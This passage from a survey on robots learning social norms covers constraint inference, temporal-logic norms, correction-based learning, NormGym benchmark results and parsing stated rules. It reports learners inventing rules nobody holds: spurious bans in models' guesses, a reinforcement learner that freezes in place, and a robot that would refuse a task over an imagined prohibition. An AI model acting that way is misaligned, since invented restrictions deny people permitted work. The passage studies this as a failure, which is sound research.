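$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)},$$

provided that no demonstration violates $C$. If one does, the probability is zero. Forbidding an attractive route makes $Z(C)$ smaller, and so makes the routes that remain more likely.

Suppose people can get from the office to the kitchen through a corridor, which takes 4 steps, or by a detour of 6 steps, and that each step costs 1 point. If both routes are allowed, the probability that someone takes the detour is

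$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-4} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.12 .$$

If the corridor is forbidden, the probability of a detour is 1, compared with 0.119 if it is allowed. A single detour is therefore about 8.4 times as likely under a ban, and three detours in a row are about 590 times as likely, since $1/0.119^3 \approx 590$.

Now suppose the corridor is the longer route, at 8 steps. People who are free to choose will still take the 6-step route 88% of the time, so seeing three people take it is only about 1.5 times more likely if the corridor is forbidden than if it is allowed. The robot therefore learns very little from seeing nobody in the corridor.

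The figure of 590 falls to about 19 if people care only a quarter as much about saving steps as assumed. The odds that the corridor is forbidden depend on both this figure and how common forbidden corridors are. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraints as equally likely beforehand, but if only one corridor in a hundred is off limits, the three detours leave the odds of a ban at about 6 to 1. The robot may also be wrong about what people want. For example, they may take the longer route because it passes the coffee machine. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally take the rewards as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits.

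Even with the right reward function, the robot may not know when the ban applies. Suppose the floor was wet during all three detours. "Never enter the corridor" and "never enter the corridor when the floor is wet" both give each detour a probability of 1. The three detours are 590 times as probable under either rule as under no ban, but they don't help the robot choose between the two rules. A hundred more detours on wet days wouldn't help, and neither would sorting the demonstrations by context, because none are from dry days.

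One demonstration on a dry day would help a lot in distinguishing a general ban on using the corridor from a ban that applies only when the floor is wet. Walking through the corridor would refute the general ban, while taking the detour would make it about 8.4 times more likely than the wet-floor ban. This assumes that the robot's state records whether the floor is wet.

Without such a demonstration, the details of the algorithm, rather than evidence about the floor, can determine which ban the robot learns. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm picks the constraint that excludes the largest share of the routes it would have predicted, without excluding any demonstrated route. If the robot's model assumes the floor is dry half the time, "never enter" excludes 88% of the predicted routes and "never enter when wet" only 44%, so the algorithm picks the wider ban. Liu and colleagues describe a variant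 that subtracts a penalty for the size of the constraint set, and a large enough penalty would favour the narrower ban.

The preference for wide bans causes a more general problem. If the robot may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best-scoring choice is always to forbid everything it hasn't seen, which is Scheutz and Little's default again. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time:

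1. Start with no constraints, and work out which routes people would be expected to take.
2. Consider each single state, action or feature as a possible ban, and discard any that a demonstration violates.
3. Add the ban that excludes the largest share of the expected routes.
4. Recalculate the expected routes and repeat, until another ban would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

The first test used a simulated 9-by-9 grid where the demonstrators had to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds, and all of them were real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Demonstrators heading right would rarely make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations did not suggest a ban. A robot that learns this way will not discover prohibitions on actions its demonstrators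 had no wish to take, and it may break one when a new task makes the forbidden action useful.

They then used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had already learned what the volunteers wanted from their walks across the same room when it was empty. It correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle, and marked enough of the obstacle's squares to keep a walker off the rest, but it also wrongly marked three free squares.

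The calculation does not distinguish norms from obstacles and other physical limits. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine, and both are inferred as constraints. A learner with a more powerful engine should keep the first and ignore the second, but it cannot tell from the demonstrations which is which.

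The method also needs demonstrators who never break the norm. If one person in a hundred cuts through the forbidden corridor, the probability of the demonstrations under a ban is zero, and the robot can't learn the ban. This is a serious limitation outside a laboratory, because people break most norms occasionally.

### Constraints that hold for other robots and other tasks

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm checks states one by one, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take a continuous range of positions. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anwar, Malik and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network that estimates whether each state and action is allowed. The robot first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current estimate. The network then learns to mark as forbidden what the robot does and the demonstrators don't, with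 a penalty for forbidding too much. These two steps repeat.

In one experiment, the demonstrator was the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state has 113 dimensions. It earned reward for moving away from its starting point, but part of the floor behind it was off limits. Walking backwards was easier than walking forwards, so an Ant trained on the reward alone would head for the forbidden area. The new method performed as well as the demonstrator. So did a variant of a standard imitation method, which trains a robot to behave indistinguishably from the demonstrator.

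The two methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned constraints to two other robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a point-shaped robot that had to move in a circle. With constraints from the new method, both robots performed as well as an expert. With constraints from the imitation method, they never entered the forbidden area, but they received less reward than robots trained without constraints. The imitation method had apparently forbidden much more than the off-limits floor. This did no harm on the original task because the Ant had no reason to go to the other places. A test on the original task can therefore miss a prohibition that is too broad.

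This transfer worked for a ban on an area of floor, which is the same area for any robot. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference often learns a constraint that transfers less well between robots. A careful demonstrator avoids both failure and every state from which failure is inevitable, and the learned constraint covers both. For example, if a cart loaded with plates is rolling towards a glass door, hitting the door is the failure, but a good driver also never comes close to the door at speed. Because a heavier cart needs more room to brake, a constraint learned from a light cart would let a heavy one come too close, while a constraint learned from a heavy cart would make a light one slow down earlier than necessary.

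Similar problems arise when a robot moves from one task to another. Suppose it has only seen people clear plates, and nobody opened the fridge. It may conclude that opening the fridge is forbidden, and then refuse to make toast because it can't fetch the butter. If it had also watched people make toast, it would have learned that opening the fridge is allowed.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, tested whether learning from several tasks helps. In their method, the robot learns a separate policy for each task but a single constraint for all of them, so the constraint can't forbid something in one task that demonstrators needed to do in another. They used a simulated Ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through, but with a penalty. The learner had to infer where the walls were from ten tasks with different routes through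 the maze.

When the learner used demonstrations from only one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. With demonstrations from all ten tasks, it recovered the maze approximately, and its policies matched the demonstrators in both reward and constraint violations. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining them, by averaging or by taking the maximum, did not work, so the benefit came from fitting one constraint to all the tasks at once, not just from having more data.

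In this experiment, constraints learned from several tasks clearly transferred better than constraints learned from one. But the experiment was a simulation, and all ten tasks took place in the same maze. Kim and colleagues also assume that the constraints stay the same from task to task. That is reasonable for "don't break the plates" in one kitchen, but it leaves open what the robot should do in a different kitchen with different norms.

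Their mathematical results indicate that, to identify a constraint completely, the learner needs as many suitably different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. For the supermarket grid with only four moves, that would be 437 × 4 = 1,748 policies. The requirement is much weaker if the robot only has to behave well on average and its future tasks resemble those it has learned from. This aim is probably more realistic, but it offers no protection on an unusual task.

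Kim and colleagues' method also requires knowing the reward for every task. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement. The robot treats any mixture of demonstrated behaviours as safe and everything else as unsafe. In simulated driving, constraints learned this way transferred safely to different tasks and environments, while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often learned unsafe policies. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to mixtures of what it has seen can't really generalise, and may do very badly on a new task. Both could be right, since a robot can stay safe while failing at its task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents an algorithm that trades some safety for better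 performance. It scores each action by both its expected reward and its estimated safety, so the robot may take a promising step that could turn out to be unsafe.

Recent work tries to learn more from fewer demonstrations by choosing which ones to collect. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) generates demonstrations chosen to reveal the unknown constraint. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do something similar for rewards in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rewards can transfer if the demonstrations come from environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways. Their learner first goes through all the available environments in turn, then asks for demonstrations wherever they would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. This needed significantly fewer demonstrations.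 The corridor example suggests why. After three detours on wet days, a robot would learn more from one walk on a dry day than from a hundred more on wet days.

### Norms that depend on what happened earlier

Two shoppers stand at a supermarket exit, each with a chicken in a basket, but only one has paid and may leave. If the robot's state contains only its position and what it is carrying, the two situations are identical. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives leaving the same score in both, so it cannot penalise leaving without paying unless it also penalises leaving after paying. The constraints of Anwar and colleagues have the same limitation, because their network evaluates each state and action without using the history that led to them.

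The usual reply is that the designer can add memory to the state. If the state records whether the shopper has paid, the two situations become different states, and an ordinary reward function can treat them differently. The problem therefore lies in the description of the state, not in rewards as such. But the designer has to know that payment matters before the robot starts learning, and robots are meant to learn norms because nobody has listed them all. The designer also cannot record everything that has happened, because the number of states would grow with every step.

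Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use the norm itself to determine what the robot must remember. They write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "at some future time" and "until" to ordinary logic. A standard procedure then turns the formula into an automaton, which moves between a limited number of conditions as events occur. The automaton for "don't leave with goods until you have paid" has only three conditions: not yet paid, paid, and left without paying. The robot plans using both the state of the world and the condition of the automaton, so the only history it has to remember is what the norm requires.

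This works if the robot already has the norm. To learn one, it has to search for formulas that fit the behaviour it has observed. Kasenberg and Scheutz aimed to do this in their companion paper, *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017). According to *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, the search found formulas that explained the behaviour in several simple domains. It returns a set of candidates, none of which is better than another in every respect, so someone still has to choose among them. *ILCL* (2025) uses temporal logic in constraint inference, so that a learned constraint can depend on the order of events. But Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that people who want a robot to use explicit norms often still have to write them by hand.

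### Weighing norms that conflict

Explicit formulas also let a robot recognise when its norms conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz's example is a vacuum-cleaning robot in a building where a person wanders from room to room making messes, some of which can injure people or damage the robot. Each norm has a weight that expresses its importance:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
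| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

At every time step, the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm adds its weight to the plan's penalty for that step, and the robot looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose the person is talking on the phone and about to step into a room with a dangerous mess. To warn them, the robot has to suspend the norm against interrupting for one step, which carries a penalty of 5. If it stays silent and the person gets hurt, it has to suspend the norm against injury, which carries a penalty of at least 40,000. So the robot interrupts, and the norm against interrupting applies again as soon as it has spoken.

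How a robot resolves a conflict can depend on its discount factor $\gamma$ as well as the weights. Suppose that cleaning up a certain mess would damage the robot for one step, with a penalty of 200, and that otherwise the mess will stay forever, with a penalty of 1 per step. If $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving the mess has a total discounted penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the robot leaves it. If $\gamma = 0.999$, the total is 1,000, so the robot cleans up the mess and is damaged, even though the designer probably chose $\gamma$ without thinking about vacuuming.

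Kasenberg and Scheutz later developed a method for inferring the weights from behaviour. Given a set of norms and some demonstrations, it searches for the weights that best explain what the demonstrators did when they couldn't obey every norm. If one person interrupts a phone call to give a warning, the robot can infer that preventing injury outweighs politeness, but not by how much, because weights of 6 and 5 would explain the interruption as well as 40,000 and 5. Estimating the difference requires demonstrations of a range of conflicts. Serious conflicts are rare, and nobody should stage them to train a robot.

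Scheutz and Little write that these earlier methods came with formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains. The robot has to plan over every combination of the world's state and the conditions of all the automata, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added norm. If each of the twelve norms in the simulated supermarket needed an automaton with only two conditions, the 437 positions would become 437 × 2¹² = 1,789,952 states. The robot would also have 2¹² = 4,096 ways of keeping or suspending norms at each step. Learning the weights is harder still, because the robot has to compare the demonstrations with what it would do under different weights.

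Scheutz and Little's own method avoids this growth by storing only a few actions for each state. But it has no weights, so if two norms conflict in the supermarket, the robot can only do what it has seen a demonstrator do in the same position.

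## Learning from corrections and sanctions

If a robot reaches for Casey's mug and somebody says "Don't", the robot learns that the act was forbidden, not just inconvenient, which is hard to learn from demonstrations alone. But the robot can't tell from the rebuke which feature of the act was wrong. Suppose the mug was Casey's, blue, and on the table, and it was lunchtime. The ban might depend on any combination of these four features, from none of them ("never pick up a mug") to all of them ("never pick up Casey's blue mugs from the table at lunchtime"). This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. All 16 forbid what the robot just did, so the rebuke doesn't eliminate any of them.

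If the robot then picks up Robin's blue mug from the same table and nobody objects, it can drop the eight rules that don't mention Casey. If it picks up Casey's green mug and gets a second rebuke, it can drop the four remaining rules that apply only to blue mugs. The last four differ in whether they apply in other places and at other times of day. This reasoning works only if people object to every violation and to nothing else.

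People are rarely so consistent, and many of their sanctions are vaguer than "Don't". Wynn and colleagues point out that people often show disapproval through silence, avoidance or exclusion. Online communities often remove a post without explaining why. If a robot's colleagues stop talking to it in the afternoon, it has to work out which of its acts that day they disapproved of before it can identify which feature of that act was wrong.

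### Finding the feature behind a correction

Much of the work on learning from corrections and sanctions uses physical corrections, where a person pushes a robot's arm onto a different path. A push is more informative than a rebuke because it shows the robot what to do instead.

Pushing a robot's arm usually changes several things at once. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, the cup it is carrying may also end up higher and closer to the person. A robot that updated its reward function for every feature that changed could learn to hold cups high and near people's faces. The method in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) therefore assumes that people correct one feature at a time. The robot infers which feature the person probably meant to correct and updates only that one, though it can choose a different one a moment later. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for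 Reward Learning* (2026) reports that an early version of this idea, updating only the feature that changed most, reduced unintended learning. The robot can still guess wrong, because the feature that changed most isn't always the one the person cared about.

The right feature may also be missing from the robot's list. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), participants each pushed a robot once while it carried out a task, and an algorithm estimated how well each feature on the list could explain the push. The estimates were close to zero when people were correcting something that no listed feature covered. Methods that learned from those pushes anyway changed the weights of the listed features, and so learned something the participants had not meant to teach.

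A robot can avoid this by ignoring pushes it can't explain, but then the person has to keep pushing. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a better response for one common case, where an object has moved. The robot had learned to keep its distance from a laptop in one position. After the laptop moved, a person pushed the robot's arm away from it, but the learned feature didn't cover the new position. The robot shifted both the original path and the corrected path back to where the laptop used to be. Distance from the laptop explained the push well there, so the robot extended the feature to the new position.

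*Environment Edits* removes some of the guesswork by having the person move an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the correction. A teacher could teach a norm in much the same way, by putting Robin's mug exactly where Casey's was and letting the robot pick it up.

### Mixing instruction with evaluation

People can teach a robot with instructions as well as rebukes. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting, and could either tell it what to do or evaluate the action it proposed. Participants chose between the two based on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done, and how much it seemed to have learned, and 89.5% used both. Chi and Malle found in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023) that the choice also depended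 on how much people had come to trust the robot.

Teaching algorithms of the time typically accepted only one kind of feedback. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, combined the two. Their robot has a reward function with adjustable weights $w$. From this it calculates $Q_w(s,a)$, the long-term value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and chooses actions with probability

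$$\pi(a \mid s; w) = \frac{e^{Q_w(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q_w(s,b)}} .$$

If the teacher names the right action, $a^*$, the robot adjusts $w$ to make that action more probable. If the teacher instead gives the robot's own action a score $f$, the robot makes that action more probable when $f$ is positive and less probable when $f$ is negative. Written as one quantity for the robot to reduce, this is

$$-\sum_{\text{instructions}} \log \pi(a^* \mid s; w) \;-\; \sum_{\text{scores}} f \, \log \pi(a \mid s; w) .$$

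An instruction therefore works like a score of +1 for an action the robot may not have tried. Under this formula, the robot also learns less from a rebuke than from an instruction. Suppose the robot can move in four directions and gives each a probability of 25%. "Go left" makes left more likely and the other three less likely. A score of −1 for going right makes right less likely but leaves the other three equally likely.

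Hsiung and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-10 grid with cells of five colours, where the robot had to reach a goal cell while avoiding prohibited colours. The teachers were computer programs. One type scored each action by its long-term consequences, given how the robot currently behaved. Far-sighted robots trained this way reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted ones broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. A simpler teacher worked better. It judged only the latest action, assuming the robot would behave perfectly from then on, and deducted extra points for an immediate violation.

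Mixing these simpler scores with instructions also worked well. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more scoring tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% scoring gave the best compromise, but the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

Colour was the only feature in these robots' reward function, so a bad score in one red cell counted against every red cell, and the robots never had to work out which feature the score was about. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), teachers had more control over scope because they could say which rooms were acceptable to cross instead of commenting on single moves. Somebody had to divide the grid into rooms first, but the robot learned faster and performed better, presumably because each comment covered a whole room.

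### Learning an arbitrary norm in 200 steps

In NormGym, the test by Li and colleagues in which a newcomer joins a simulated café, the newcomer doesn't know in advance which features matter. The hidden norm is one of 50, in four families:

- *Access* (12 norms) covers where people may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- *Procedure* (11 norms) covers how or when people may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
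- *Coordination* (16 norms) covers the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to zigzag.
- *Allocation* (11 norms) covers who gets what. In one case, people in orange shirts have to sit at the top left.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café with five to nine others, at least one of whom ignores the norm. At each step, the model receives an image of the room, chooses a move, and outputs its best guess about the norm. It uses its final guess in the tests and cannot revise it. Each test has two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving, and the experimenters arrange the room so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without violating the norm. Each norm has three tests in the same café and three in an unseen layout, such as a bank or a library, for a total of 300 tests.

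The table gives joint success in percent, first for the café and then for the unseen layout.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 / 69.4 | 48.5 / 54.5 | 66.7 / 54.2 | 30.3 / 24.2 | 55.3 / 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 / 44.4 | 45.5 / 57.6 | 20.8 / 29.2 | 48.5 / 36.4 | 44.0 / 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 / 36.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 37.5 / 14.6 | 15.2 / 15.2 | 24.0 / 16.7 |
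| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 / 100 | 84.8 / 84.8 | 91.7 / 83.4 | 84.8 / 87.8 | 90.7 / 88.7 |
| Best human for each norm | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 | 88 / 100 | 67 / 67 | 88 / 88 |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. The tasks themselves were easy for the strongest model, Opus 5, which reached 95.7% of its goals there, including those it reached while breaking the norm.

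The human figures in the table count only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. The 88% therefore shows that people can solve most of the tests, but not that an average person would beat Opus 5.

Opus 5 lost only four points in unseen layouts, so most of what it learned in the café transferred. Keeping its guess in words probably helped, since "leave by the left door" makes sense in any building with a left door. Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners, which store no rule in words, for a million steps on each norm. On access norms, the better of the two versions achieved 44.4% in the café but 8.3% elsewhere.

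Penalties also taught these learners to avoid moving. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version reached every goal in the café. With the penalties, it reached only 10.7% of its goals and spent more than half its steps waiting, because it had learned that moving was risky but not which moves were forbidden.

### What the models learned from other people

The language models' guesses about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw somebody else break it, and hardly at all after they saw people comply. But human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

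In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that nobody may move within six cells of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other people make 173 such moves without getting a red cross, but it kept the rule until its own move got a cross at step 96.

Since every violation in the café gets a cross, one unmarked move should have been enough to refute the rule. Even if the community had overlooked nine violations out of ten, the chance of 173 in a row going unmarked would have been $0.9^{173}$, or about 1 in 80 million.

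The set-up may have contributed to this pattern. The written prompt pointed out the newcomer's own crosses, but the model had to spot other people's in the picture. The model's memory covered the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps on which the newcomer had been penalised, so someone else's cross could disappear from view almost immediately. This may account for some of the gap between the model's own violations and other people's, but it does little to explain the 173 moves, because about three new crosses appeared at every step.

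The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the norm and getting crosses. The final guesses also contained many rules that didn't exist. When Li and colleagues split the guesses into separate rules, 43% of Opus 5's were spurious. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 correctly described how to queue but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. The tests detect an invented ban only if it stops the newcomer from reaching its goals or causes a real violation, so a model can score well even if its guess puts much of the café off limits.

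GPT-5.6 Sol didn't just copy the other agents. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had scored 100% and gave all the other agents an additional habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. A smaller model tested by Wynn and colleagues did worse, copying individual quirks. However, Li and colleagues' test used only norms that were already easy for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on one of the two where its score fell, it interpreted the pauses as a rule about giving way.

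Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same four families. They trained it to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other people's moves broke the norm. Joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 tests). Training on only one of these tasks gave at most 2%.

Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at judging other people's moves from 53.4%, close to chance, to 83.6%, but the model still hardly changed its guesses after watching those moves. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

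NormGym is also easier to learn in than a real café. The norm never changes, the other agents follow scripts, sanctions are immediate and visible to everyone, and nobody gets a cross by mistake. A robot in an office would have to cope with people who overlook a violation, disagree about the norm, or wait until the next day to complain.

### Learning from compliance with Bayes' rule

Learning from other people's compliance is possible without any sanctions at all. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave a simulated agent a list of 68 candidate norms, each a prohibition or an obligation. After watching someone take action $a$ in state $s$, the agent updates its belief in each candidate norm $\nu$ separately:

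$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\nu)\; \pi(a \mid s, \nu) .$$

The last term is the probability that the person would take that action if $\nu$ were the norm. The agent calculates it by planning from that person's point of view, assuming that people usually choose actions that serve their own interests and comply with the norm.

Suppose that taking an apple from a neighbour's land is worth 1 point more than walking past, and that breaking a norm costs 5 points. People then take the apple 73% of the time if no norm forbids it and about 2% of the time if one does. Seeing somebody walk past multiplies the odds that a norm exists by about 3.7, while seeing somebody take the apple divides them by about 40. An agent that reasoned this way would have dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken rule after a few of the 173 moves.

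Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world of apple orchards beside a river that gradually becomes polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from other people's land and a duty for cleaners to clean the river. A newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions.

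The newcomer also learned many norms that nobody held. By the end it had accepted 83% of the norms the others followed, on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or about four out of roughly thirteen. When the others followed just one norm, only 6% of the accepted norms were real.

Some of these errors arose because the newcomer assumed that behaviour it never saw was forbidden. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% polluted, and concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. Other errors arose because the newcomer updated each rule separately. If people clean the river whenever it is more than 30% polluted, their behaviour also supports a rule with a threshold of 40%, and the newcomer could accept both rules.

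The newcomer also underestimated a norm that people found hard to follow. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's confidence in this duty was only 0.4, because it treated failed attempts as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

The method learns quickly because it makes strong assumptions. The newcomer assumes that everyone shares the same norms and already knows them, so a group still working out its norms would mislead it. It sees everything that happens, and it knows what the others want well enough to predict what they would do under each rule. The real norms must also be among the 68 candidates. The list therefore fixes in advance which features a norm can depend on, much as colour did for the robot of Hsiung and colleagues, whereas a language model in NormGym can write down any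 rule it comes up with.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the initial probabilities of different norms. It could also propose candidate norms in words, and a separate program could then check each one against everything people had done, so that 173 counterexamples would count even if the language model failed to account for them. The program would still have to predict how people would act under each proposed norm, which is much harder in an office kitchen than in an orchard where people only want to collect apples.

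## Turning stated rules into robot behaviour

A robot has to guess much less when it is told a rule than when it is corrected. If a nurse tells a delivery robot, "Don't run in the hospital," the robot learns at once which action the nurse objects to and where. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the café roughly doubled when the experimenters told it the norm. But the robot still has to turn the nurse's instruction into a limit on what its wheels do, and it can make a mistake at every step.

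### From a sentence to a movement

The robot first has to parse the sentence, which means working out its grammar and the meaning of each word. Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus describe a program that learns norms from plain English in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*. Its parser initially keeps every possible meaning of an ambiguous word like "run", and the program then discards meanings that don't describe something people do. In "You can run in the park", this rules out the sense of "run" used for flowing water. It wouldn't help with "Don't charge in the corridor", because a robot can both rush and charge its battery.

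Next, the robot has to identify the deontic type, meaning whether the statement prohibits, permits or requires an action. "Don't" usually marks a prohibition, but other wordings are ambiguous. "People don't run in the hospital" could be a rule or a description of what people do. "You can't run in the hospital" could be a ban or a statement that the listener is unable to run, as a wheeled robot would be.

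The robot also has to separate the action from the context. Here running is the action and the hospital is the context, so the robot can store the rule as $\text{Forbidden}(\text{run}, \text{hospital})$.

Then it has to ground both terms. A robot on wheels never runs in the literal sense, so somebody has to decide what counts as running, say moving faster than 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. "The hospital" becomes a region $H$ on the robot's map. If $x_t$ is the robot's position at time $t$ and $v_t$ its velocity, the rule is now

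$$x_t \in H \;\Rightarrow\; |v_t| \le 1.5\ \text{m/s} \quad \text{at every time } t .$$

If the new wing is missing from the map, the robot will speed through it. If a limit of 1.5 metres per second is too fast for a ward full of people on crutches, the robot can obey the formula and still do what the nurse was trying to prevent.

Finally, the robot has to check its plans against the formula. This works if the plans include speeds, but many robots plan in coarse commands such as "go to ward 3". Every such plan would pass the check because it doesn't specify a speed. The robot could still break the rule, because a separate controller sets the speed and has no record of the rule.

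These errors compound. If a robot gets each of the five steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole chain correctly about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$).

### Telling "people do" from "you should"

Olson and Forbus (2021) tackled the first part of this path, from the sentence to the stored norm. Their program stores each norm in a frame with four slots:

- the *behaviour*, such as eating;
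- the *context*, such as a bus, which can stay empty;
- the *evaluation*, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible;
- the *prevalence*, which runs from "continuously" through "often", "sometimes" and "rarely" to "never".

The last two slots separate what people should do from what they do. "You should not steal" fills the evaluation slot and "People sometimes steal" fills the prevalence slot, so neither sentence counts as evidence against the other. This differs from Malle and colleagues' definition, under which a rule that hardly anyone follows is not a norm. Olson and Forbus object that people demand that others not cheat even though cheating is common. The separation seems useful for a robot that learns partly by watching, because the robot could otherwise conclude from seeing many people cheat that cheating is acceptable.

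The program determines the evaluation from the wording. "Should", "must", "ought to" and bare commands like "Sit in church" mean obligatory, "can" and "may" mean optional, and "should not", "cannot" and "do not" mean impermissible. The parser extracts a negation, an act of eating and a location from "Do not eat on the bus", and the program fills the slots with *impermissible*, *eating* and *bus*.

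People often contradict each other, so the program also has to combine evidence. Each sentence puts a weight of 0.9 on its own evaluation and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. To combine two sources, the program multiplies their weights, discards the products that contradict each other and rescales the rest. Suppose a bus driver allows eating and a friend forbids it. Each side gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, another 0.01 stays uncommitted, and the program discards the contradictory 0.81. After rescaling, each side has 0.09/0.19 = 0.47. In the example that Olson and Forbus give, five sources comment on eating on the bus. Applying the rule to each in turn gives these intervals for the belief that eating there is permitted:

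| Source | Sentence | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | "You may eat on the bus." | [0.90, 1.00] |
| Friend | "You should not eat on the bus." | [0.47, 0.53] |
| Second friend | "Do not eat on the bus." | [0.08, 0.09] |
| Stranger | "You should eat on the bus." | [0.15, 0.16] |
| Sign on the bus | "You can eat on the bus." | [0.52, 0.52] |

A narrow interval doesn't mean that the sources agree, which is also true of Sarathy and colleagues' belief intervals. The program also gives the driver and the sign, which presumably carry some authority on a bus, no more weight than the stranger.

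Olson and Forbus tested their program on 100 sentences that express a norm or a habit and 135 that don't, such as "Karli yelled in the library." It recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in 4 of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. That was a good result for 2021, but the questions were about the same sentences the program had learned from, and Olson and Forbus had made sure those sentences covered every wording their rules could handle.

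The test could also miss misreadings. One of the sentences was "You should eat in the kitchen", which the program took as evidence that eating is obligatory in a kitchen. Most speakers would mean that anyone who eats should do it there. Because another sentence merely allowed eating in the kitchen, the test only checked whether the program treated it as permitted, which it did. The program also turned "Walk in the hallway" into a duty to walk. The speaker probably meant "don't run", but a robot with this duty would violate it whenever it stood still in a hallway.

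### Using norms to interpret an order

A robot sometimes needs norms to understand a sentence. Suppose a clean mug and a dirty mug are on the table, and someone serving coffee says "Hand me the mug". The words fit both, but people don't serve coffee in dirty mugs, so the speaker probably means the clean one. If the speaker is washing up, the same words probably refer to the dirty one.

Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, built this reasoning into a physical robot. It goes through most of the steps from sentence to action:

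1. Speech recognition turns the sound into words, and a parser turns the words into a logical expression for grasping an unknown object.
2. Another component classifies the sentence as an instruction and not a statement.
3. The robot lists everything it can see that the word "mug" fits.
4. It checks each candidate against its norms, given the task and the setting, and drops those that would involve a violation.
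5. It passes the remaining object to the parts that plan and carry out the movement.

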